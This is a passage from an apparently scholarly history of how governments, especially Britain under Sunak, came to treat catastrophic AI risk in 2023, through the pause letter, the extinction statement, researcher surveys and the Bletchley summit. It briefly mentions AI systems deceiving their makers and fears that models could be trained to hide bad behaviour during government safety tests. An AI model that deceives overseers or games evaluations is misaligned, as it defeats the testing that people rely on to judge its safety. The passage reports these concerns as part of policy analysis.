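ChatGPT put AI on the policy agenda, but for the first five months catastrophic risk was not part of that agenda. A strict version of the evidence explanation, in which seeing the systems was enough to make officials fear a catastrophe, therefore fits these events poorly.

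Its defenders can reply, with some justification, that officials needed several months to absorb what they had seen. The white paper grew out of a July 2022 policy paper and more than 130 responses to it, and GPT-4 came out only 15 days before publication, leaving very little time to rethink a document that ministers had to agree on. Some outside experts were also in no hurry. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, quoted Adam Leon Smith, who worked on AI standards, as advising the government to wait a few months before deciding what to do, if anything. The mood did change later. In its response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

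Slow drafting does not explain what officials wrote, though. They had time to add a case study on language models, and in it they judged that rules would be premature, which looks more like a decision than a delay. Hunt could have changed a speech overnight, and the Italians acted within ten days once they had a breach to investigate. Chinese regulators had three more months before they issued their final rules in July, and those still dealt mainly with content.

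The British case alone cannot show whether time to think or warnings from famous scientists changed officials' minds, because officials had both in the ten weeks between the white paper and the summit announcement. A weaker version of the evidence explanation is still quite plausible. ChatGPT may have made people in government willing to listen to warnings that had been around for years, but they needed others to tell them what to fear.

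## Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A week later, ministers in London published their own sketch of a reporting rule for large training runs, presumably drafted without seeing the letter, so officials who wanted a measure now had several to choose from.

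No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, says in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the proposed pause was there "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought politicians had since become able to discuss AI's harms. Both men had signed the letter and so had an interest in believing that it mattered.

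Yoshua Bengio's signature matters more than the total, which eventually passed 31,000 by the institute's count. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He had no record of public alarm about runaway AI. On 5 April he wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" (quoted in Matuschak, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*).

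### Why two pioneers had not spoken earlier

On 1 May the New York Times published an interview with Hinton, who was 75 and had just left Google. He said a few people had believed that machines could become smarter than humans, but he and most others had thought it was way off. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer away". It also reports that he had considered language models powerful but inferior to people, and began to change his mind only in 2022.

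Hinton's new argument was that many copies of one model can learn different things and share them at once. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said this was "as if you had 10,000 people" who all knew whatever any one of them had learned. People pass on knowledge far more slowly, by talking and writing, so Hinton thought a digital system might overtake the brain even if it learned in a cruder way.

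Press reports suggested that Google had kept Hinton quiet, and he objected on the day the interview came out. In a post reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that he thought Google had behaved responsibly. Much later he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his departure so that he could speak freely. In March 2023, while still at Google, he had told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, then added, "That's all I'll say", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. His job at Google may explain that reserve, but it does not explain the years before, when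 by his own account he did not think the danger was near.

Bengio gives a much fuller explanation in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about losing control of machines smarter than people, by Stuart Russell, a leading AI textbook author. He understood the argument but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". Human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also assumed that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He continued his research, "somehow looking the other way".

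When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. He had spent years trying to make neural networks reason deliberately, and had argued in his papers that existing methods lacked some ingredient for it. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, though as far as he could tell OpenAI had mostly just used more computing power and more or better data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

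These are recollections, and people tend to remember their own motives kindly. Bengio allows for this, writing that scientists find it painful to think they may have contributed to something destructive and reach for reassuring arguments instead. Still, both men say they had thought the danger remote, and neither says he had hidden a worry for fear of looking foolish. In 2016 the White House also gave the remoteness of the danger as its reason for waiting, and said it was relying on experts.

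Time reported that Bengio needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to what he had seen in ChatGPT. He understood the technology better than almost anyone, so ministers with no technical training can hardly be called slow for not having reached the same conclusion by late March.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a 22-word statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

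The pause letter had made a demand that would have cost the leading companies money, and had also raised worries about propaganda and lost jobs. The new statement proposed no measures, which made it much easier to sign, and it gave officials a reason to act but no indication of what to do. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a different reason for the brevity. It can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks, and the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously, so that everybody would know this and know that everybody else did. A scientist who had worried alone could now see that Hinton worried too, and could assume that a minister or journalist had also noticed.

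Some officeholders signed, including Ted Lieu, the California congressman who had used ChatGPT to draft a resolution in January, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. So did professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, and CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A missing signature is weaker evidence of disagreement than a refusal, since some people may never have been invited to sign. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly disagreed with the statement.

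### What the rest of the field thought

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about AI risk, but they may not be typical of their profession. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times since 2016, with nearly the same questions. Each time, she and her colleagues wrote individually to researchers who had recently published at leading conferences.

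For the central question, respondents assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question sets no deadline, so an answer of 5 per cent for that outcome is not a forecast for this century.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Year by which researchers gave machines even odds of beating people at every task | Wanted more priority for safety research |
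|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 | 48% |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

The figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey with reworded questions, which received 524 responses, a rate of 20 per cent. AI Impacts gives the respondents' median for a similar outcome as 2 per cent.

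ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that period, the typical researcher came to expect human-level AI sooner but did not come to see it as more dangerous. The forecast arrival date moved 13 years earlier in a little over one year, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome did not change, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent and the share of researchers who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. On two separate questions that asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the medians stayed at 5 and 10 per cent.

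Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 figure. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but people who have hardly considered a question are probably guessing. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The 5 per cent figure therefore deserves little weight, but its stability across surveys deserves more, since the method was almost the same each time and any bias was probably similar too.

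So the field as a whole did not become more alarmed in 2023. Researchers' views had shifted earlier, largely unnoticed. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from about half to more than two thirds. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found that the most striking difference between the two surveys was a new group of very pessimistic respondents. Governments showed no sign of noticing, though they could not easily have missed the subject altogether, because the 2016 survey became one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017.

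In the 2022 survey, 58 per cent of researchers agreed that Russell's argument about misaligned machines pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on that problem than on others in AI. Many scientists evidently took the same position as British ministers had in their 2021 strategy, that the concern was legitimate but could wait.

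### LeCun, Gebru and the charge of distraction

When the extinction statement came out, LeCun replied that superhuman AI did not exist, and that until somebody had a basic design for even dog-level AI, it was too early to discuss how to make it safe. A table in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent.

His case depends on the empirical claim that nobody yet knew what human-level AI would look like. Bengio had believed this until that winter. He changed his mind because GPT-4 had made progress on reasoning without any new principle that he could see, which suggested that the design for human-level AI might already exist and need only more computing power. For people who remained unsure, he cited a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to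 play this down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that scientists should be slow to assert that something like this will happen, but that governments should not wait for certainty.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers the less flattering explanation that many skilled researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That may be true of survey respondents, but LeCun had argued about the subject in public for years.

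Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, objected to the warnings for other reasons. She had co-written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and the pause letter cited it as evidence. Within days, she and her co-authors rejected the letter's use of their work, saying that the harms that mattered were those already happening. In June she called talk of extinction a diversion, promoted by some of the people investing in AI companies. An editorial in Nature that summer similarly argued that such talk encouraged a race between nations and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate.

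Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn this objection into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The main premise is that talk of extinction raises investment, lets executives dominate policy discussion while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment soared, but say a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened scientists at the same time. They add that many who signed the extinction statement had no stake in an AI company. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but its point about causation is sound.

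The events of 2023 give the objection limited support. Present harms still received attention, since regulators in Italy and the United States had already taken them up. But a prime minister has time for only a few subjects, and an international summit devoted to frontier AI was bound to leave others out. Gebru's complaint is more convincing about who got into such meetings than about the total amount of attention. Her priorities also had support within the field. In Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey, 86 per cent of the researchers thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

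Häggström thought the two camps should unite against the leading developers, since neither was getting what it wanted, but they have not. Futurism reports that Bengio warned in a more recent talk of AI systems that deceive their makers, and that a critic, Reisner, complained that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already affecting public debate.

### From scientists to officials

Before 2023 Bengio had better access to governments than almost any other AI scientist. He helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he led the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, a body that several governments had set up to get expert advice. In those years he favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and thought existential dangers lay in the distant future. This is the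 best evidence for the expert explanation, because officials were listening to a leading scientist who was not telling them to worry about catastrophe.

On 25 July 2023, Bengio testified before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman in May, and urged action against threats to democracy, society and national security. In September he joined the advisory board of the British taskforce on frontier AI, and in November the governments at Bletchley chose him to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. These appointments show that governments valued his warnings, but not that the warnings had prompted them to act. Britain had announced the summit before it appointed him, and the White House had secured the companies' voluntary commitments four days before he testified.

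The spring dates fit the expert explanation better. On 24 April, a week before Hinton's interview, British ministers were still presenting their new taskforce mainly as a way to promote growth. Sunak announced the safety summit eight days after the extinction statement. That is a very short time to conceive a summit, so the statement may only have strengthened an idea that officials already had. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the dates alone are not enough to separate their influence from that of the scientists.

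This explanation fits China less well. Prominent Chinese scientists signed the statement, yet the rules Chinese regulators issued six weeks later still dealt mainly with content, so expert endorsement was not enough to change policy everywhere. Chinese officials may have listened in private, or a petition from an American non-profit may have carried little weight in Beijing.

Governments did not become steadily more concerned between 2016 and 2022, although surveys showed researchers increasingly asking for more work on safety. The change in 2023 therefore probably depended on who was speaking and how easily others could hear them, rather than on expert opinion as such. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) observed that sounding the alarm had become popular with figures as varied as Elon Musk and Henry Kissinger, but that the worries of insiders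 were attracting particular attention. Hinton was criticising his own life's work, which made him hard to dismiss as a crank or a salesman. A median estimate of 5 per cent from anonymous researchers was easier to ignore. The expert explanation still depends partly on the evidence explanation, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded Hinton and Bengio, whose warnings were then much more likely to persuade ministers than the systems alone.

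The ridicule explanation gains less support, because it holds that people were already worried and kept quiet, whereas Hinton and Bengio say they had not been very worried. It may fit some less famous researchers better, since nearly half of the respondents to the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance and few of them said so publicly. But they may have been silent because the danger seemed distant or because they thought it was somebody else's job, and the survey does not distinguish these motives from embarrassment. There was some mockery, which the Center for AI Safety thought serious enough to design its statement around, and Bengio complained of colleagues who dismissed other people's views as science fiction.

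The statement probably made it safer for politicians to warn about AI. In March, researchers had publicly corrected Senator Chris Murphy when he tried to. By the end of May, politicians could quote two Turing Award winners instead of explaining how ChatGPT worked.

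## The British government from March to November 2023

The March white paper was still British policy when the extinction statement came out on 30 May. The next day Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as "keenly light touch" and nervous about giving its principles the force of law or setting up a new regulator. A week later, Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. Little that his ministers had published suggested he would do so, and the people involved disagree about how it happened.

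### A new department with the old policy

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 7 February 2023, which gave science, digital policy and AI their own cabinet minister. If the ownership explanation is right, this should have made some difference. The white paper the department published seven weeks later had only one clause on existential risk.

It may have been too soon to expect more. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously. He reports that many of the new department's civil servants spent months without an office, an email address or equipment. Meanwhile, several bodies, including the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, competed for staff, money and control of AI policy, and none had authority over other departments. Sources who were involved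 in these disputes may not always be reliable. One insisted that the Office for AI published nothing in 2023, although its name is on the white paper.

Ian Hogarth, who came in that June to run the government's AI taskforce, gave a similar account to a House of Lords inquiry in September (Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023)). When he arrived, he said, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the secretary of state. So Britain had had a minister responsible for AI since February, but she had almost nobody who could tell her how worried to be. This suggests that making a minister responsible achieves little without expertise, which is a weaker claim than the ownership explanation makes.

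### April: an essay and a taskforce

On 13 April the Financial Times published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by Hogarth, then a technology investor. He argued that a few companies were racing, with little oversight, to build machines far more capable than people, and that governments should step in. Eleven days later ministers announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce.

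The essay almost certainly did not cause the announcement, because the white paper had already mentioned the taskforce in March. It probably had more to do with the government's choice of Hogarth as the taskforce's chair on 18 June. He answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By then the taskforce's main task for the coming months was safety research before the summit.

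Ministers set up the new office in April with £100 million, mainly to promote growth. By June, within eight weeks, they had changed its main purpose to safety and kept the same budget. This fits Kingdon's idea that solutions are often available before the problems they end up solving. It also complicates the ownership explanation. The office existed before the new concern about catastrophe, but it cannot have caused that concern because nobody had yet asked it to work on catastrophic risk.

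### May: Hiroshima and Downing Street

Sunak's public language began to change on 18 May, when he promised "guardrails" for AI as leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies gathered in Hiroshima. The threats mentioned in LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) were job losses and disinformation, and BT had just announced that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs, partly because of AI and automation. The G7 leaders agreed to hold joint talks on generative AI, which gave Sunak an international process to build on, but extinction was not the focus.

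Some people in government had apparently been thinking about worse outcomes in private. One former official told Dunn that the government's first worry was a "Terminator 2 scenario", with chatbots running amok and launching nuclear weapons. Boris Johnson had joked about the same films at the United Nations in 2019. Dunn also reports that Geoffrey Hinton warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence. According to someone who was there, Hinton was mainly worried about persuasion, and said that Donald Trump, whom nobody thought superintelligent, had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting". Dunn places the meeting shortly after ChatGPT's release. If it took place before May, Hinton was telling a minister things that he was hardly saying in public, and the white paper does not reflect them. That would be some evidence for the ridicule explanation, but it rests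 on anonymous recollections from three years later.

Dunn credits much of the prime minister's interest to Henry de Zoete, a former Conservative adviser who had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman. When de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government.

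Dunn puts de Zoete's arrival in 2022, which would make him an early cause of the turn, but the Guardian reported his appointment as an AI adviser in June 2023, after Sunak had announced the summit. The best-known White House meeting with AI executives took place on 4 May 2023, and the White House listed Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among those present. That suggests de Zoete was involved by May, perhaps informally, but it does not support a 2022 date unless the executives had also made an earlier, less public visit.

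On 24 May Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, met Sunak in Downing Street. There are three main accounts of the meeting. The UK government published *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) the same day. For TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the journalist Billy Perrigo spoke to two people with knowledge of the meeting. Sunak gave his account in 2026 on a podcast hosted by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft (Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment*).

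| | Officials, the same day | Two insiders, in TIME, January 2025 | Sunak, on Tools and Weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the dangers? | Both sides discussed them | Sunak, to his visitors' surprise | The company heads, who had come to warn him |
| What prompted the discussion? | Not stated | A declaration the company heads had signed, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war | Models were improving faster than their makers had expected |
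| What about a summit? | Not mentioned | Sunak invited his visitors to it | Sunak thought about the warning overnight and proposed a summit the next day |
| Did the companies offer access to their models? | Not mentioned, though they promised to work with the taskforce | Yes, before release | Not mentioned in connection with this meeting |

The declaration in TIME's version can only be the extinction statement, which came out six days after the meeting. Sunak could have heard about it early, because the organisers had to gather several hundred signatures before releasing it. The three men may already have signed by the 24th, and one of them or an official may have told him. But no account explains how he would have known, and officials did not mention a declaration that day.

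The insiders are at least as likely to have misremembered the order of events. They spoke to TIME long afterwards, when the meeting, the statement and the summit had all become part of one story. The invitation also seems to come too early. By Sunak's account, there was no summit to invite anyone to until the following day, and when he did announce one, it was for the autumn, without a date. Two such details make a faulty memory more plausible than a leaked draft, although "that November" could be Perrigo's wording.

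Sunak's account has problems too. He told Smith that the three men had probably appeared together only once before, at a congressional hearing, but no such hearing took place. Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May without the other two, and Sundar Pichai, not Hassabis, represented Google at the White House on 4 May. Sunak also has a reason to remember the companies kindly, since he now advises Microsoft and Anthropic. Anyone who had worked for him would have a reason to prefer the TIME version, in which a shrewd prime minister catches three powerful executives off guard.

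Documents from the time are a safer guide to the order of events. The official account lists existential threats among the subjects of the meeting, so Downing Street was discussing them almost a week before the statement was published. On 26 May the Guardian, citing government sources, reported that Sunak was increasingly concerned and looking for ways to tighten the white paper's approach. The statement's publication therefore cannot have started the British turn, although it may have sped it up. Hinton's interview and the pause letter both came early enough to have had an influence, as did the companies' private lobbying. The recollections are still useful evidence of what impressed people. Both versions suggest that it was what the makers of these systems thought, rather than anything a chatbot had done in front of the prime minister. (Dunn does report that Altman once played Sunak a convincing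 deepfake of his own voice.)

### June: a summit, and a promise nobody had defined

In the week after the meeting, the press reported that Sunak wanted a global AI watchdog as well as a summit. The watchdog was to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Altman had been promoting the idea, according to a forum post titled *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*. Sunak held the summit but did not get the watchdog. Inspection with legal force would have required a treaty, whereas a government can call a conference by itself.

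On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the event in the autumn, as City AM's *Sunak in DC* reported. The next day he met President Biden in Washington. Sunak recalls that Biden's support and promise to send Vice President Kamala Harris were very helpful. BNN Bloomberg (2023) saw Sunak's request for American backing as a sign that Britain was the junior partner.

Sunak says his own officials were nervous about holding a global summit on a subject that no summit had covered before, with company heads in the room and about six months to prepare. He compares their reaction to the sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which civil servants call a decision "brave" when they think it foolish. If this is right, the push came from the prime minister and the department followed, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the ownership explanation.

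On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. TIME reports that a small team in Downing Street was still working out what that access would involve. At first the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, officials could have run the models on secure government computers and studied their inner workings. The companies refused. They had spent millions on protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it hard to refuse others.

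Officials dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They decided they could do the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, as long as the companies could not watch. Some researchers feared that a company that knew the questions could train its model to hide bad behaviour. So the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. Testers could ask for the same kind of laboratory help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

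Matt Clifford, an investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs in November that the government was not asking "at this stage" for the model weights because the tests did not need them (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). That was true by then, but he did not mention that the government had asked for them earlier and the companies had refused. Because access was voluntary, officials needed the companies' goodwill more than the companies needed theirs. This episode gives some support to the industry explanation, even though the same companies had asked to be taken seriously as a danger.

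### Staffing the taskforce

Hogarth told the Lords in September that his core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant people inside government who could judge the technology for themselves. He said that investors had put about $20 million into companies trying to build superintelligent AI a decade earlier, and that the figure was now $20 billion. The money had drawn the best researchers out of universities, leaving companies "marking their own homework" on safety. Clifford's colleague Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, used the same phrase to MPs two months later and credited it to Sunak.

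After 11 weeks Hogarth's team had a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. People who had long feared catastrophe were now inside government, roughly as the advocacy explanation would predict for 2023. But they arrived too late to have caused the change, because Sunak had announced the summit before he appointed Hogarth, and Hogarth recruited the others.

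Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience and said he would announce more members. Harding's objection was much the same as Timnit Gebru's, but Harding was a Conservative peer interested in protecting vulnerable people online.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. Clifford organised it with Jonathan Black, who was on leave from the civil service. Clifford had been in the department for only about ten weeks. Sunak says his team had toured foreign capitals and company offices to persuade people to come.

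Clifford told MPs why Sunak had called the summit when he did. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment had reliably produced more capable models, but nobody could predict what the new abilities would be, and almost anyone would be able to use them. He called the moment "the calm before the storm". He thought existing models posed relatively little risk, so the government was acting on a forecast, which fits poorly with the simplest form of the evidence explanation.

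The most contentious invitation was to China. Sunak says that leaving China out would have been easier, and that he discussed the question with Biden and Biden's secretary of state and national security adviser, but he decided that rules for AI would eventually have to be global. The organisers split the programme because of the rivalry. Chinese officials attended the whole first day and a meeting of ministers on the second. Meanwhile Sunak chaired a separate session on testing models, open only to company heads and "like-minded" governments. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never meant to discuss intrusive security tests with China, and Chinese companies did not serve Western customers.

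About a hundred people attended, including Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Elon Musk. Clifford listed four results for MPs:

- Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of frontier AI and promised cooperation.
- The governments commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. It was loosely inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
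- Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. They were the seven that had made commitments to the White House in July, plus the French start-up Mistral and Musk's company.
- South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, the first of them about six months later.

The testing agreement was the most substantial of these but also the vaguest. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak did not explain how it differed from the access three of the companies had already promised in June. Clifford told MPs that it was not law and that in theory a company could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". But he said that in the summer he would have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

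Critics objected to the guest list and the subject. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", though she welcomed the late addition of nearer-term harms to the agenda. Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Mian thought the conflict between present and future risks was "massively oversold". One of the opening presentations described how a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

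Industry was also divided. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was putting people off AI. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, described three camps in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government. The "doomers" feared extinction, the optimists, including Meta's delegation, saw few serious downsides, and people like Martin saw several separate, manageable security problems. He thought the summit a success, but worried that governments would repeat the mistake of preparing for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came while criminals exploited ordinary software flaws every day.

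### An institute but no law

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October, and at Bletchley he confirmed that the taskforce would become this permanent body (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Mian told MPs that the institute had £100 million up to the end of the next financial year, and that the government intended to maintain that funding level until the end of the decade. TIME put the institute's budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart, which Harris announced in London on 1 November.

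The institute could test a model but could not stop its release. Sunak has since said that he insisted the institute was not a regulator, and that this was "key to buying the trust of the labs". His government did not put a bill on AI in the legislative programme of November 2023, although the Commons committee had recommended a narrow one. Mian said that regulators had not shown they lacked powers. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was unimpressed and pointed out that Harris had said the American institute would issue guidance to regulators on bias and labelling AI-generated content, while Britain was only thinking about doing so.

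Of the four parts of the turn, official speech, staffing and money changed in Britain, but rules did not. The approach of the March white paper survived almost intact alongside the new safety policy. We would expect this if an obstacle had outlasted the alarm, but it is hard to say which obstacle. The March budget and white paper showed that Sunak's government favoured light regulation before the three company heads came to see him. Company pressure and the government's own hopes for growth were both reasons to keep regulation light, so we cannot use the British record to distinguish the industry explanation from the rivalry explanation.

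### Why Sunak did it

Sunak says that the company heads' warning alarmed him and that the summit followed. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 he added a more practical reason, that people will not adopt a technology they are scared of (Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026)). Before the Bletchley summit, the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that he should be taken at his word because the summit was unlikely to win votes. But Dragoș Tudorache, who led work on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it". That is a fair criticism of someone who thinks the danger is already here, but Sunak's representative thought it would arrive with the next models, and on that view it was reasonable to start with tests.

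Others suspected that Sunak was thinking about his legacy. He was deeply unpopular and had to hold an election by January 2025. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, saw "a PM with one eye on his legacy" and mentioned speculation that he might later want a role in Silicon Valley. Sunak closed the summit by interviewing Musk in public, with a deference that several commentators found embarrassing. He now advises two AI companies, but that is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, since companies would naturally hire a former prime minister known for his interest in AI, whatever had caused it.

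The diplomatic reading has better support. Hardman wrote in *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?* that for Sunak, leading the conversation about AI was also about Britain's identity after Brexit. Martin observed that at the height of the Brexit crisis few people would have expected the world to let Britain lead on AI. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. If White was right, the subject attracted Sunak partly because other governments had neglected it.

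A prime minister's wish for a legacy and Britain's search for a role after Brexit can explain why Britain wanted to host something, but both existed before 2023 without leading to a summit on catastrophic risk. Something else had to make the subject respectable and urgent enough to serve those ambitions. The most likely causes are the warnings of April and May, which scientists gave in public and company heads gave in private. The British evidence does not show which group's warnings mattered more to Sunak.

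## How official texts came to speak of extinction and catastrophe

The March white paper already used the phrase "existential risks", in a clause that few people outside the field would have noticed. Seven months later Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech at the Royal Society, and within a week 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration containing the word "catastrophic". Officials had known these terms for some time, but in 2023 more senior people began to use them in more public places.

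A minister who warns of extinction in his own words risks looking foolish, and he risks less by quoting Geoffrey Hinton's warning. If the ridicule explanation is right, we would expect officials to have quoted other people at first and to have used their own words once the stigma had gone.

### From Downing Street to the Security Council

Downing Street's note on the meeting of 24 May described risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". The UK government issued it jointly with the three company heads, so the phrase came from the people building the technology as well as from Sunak. Because the note recorded only what the participants had discussed, a reader could not tell whether Sunak believed any of it.

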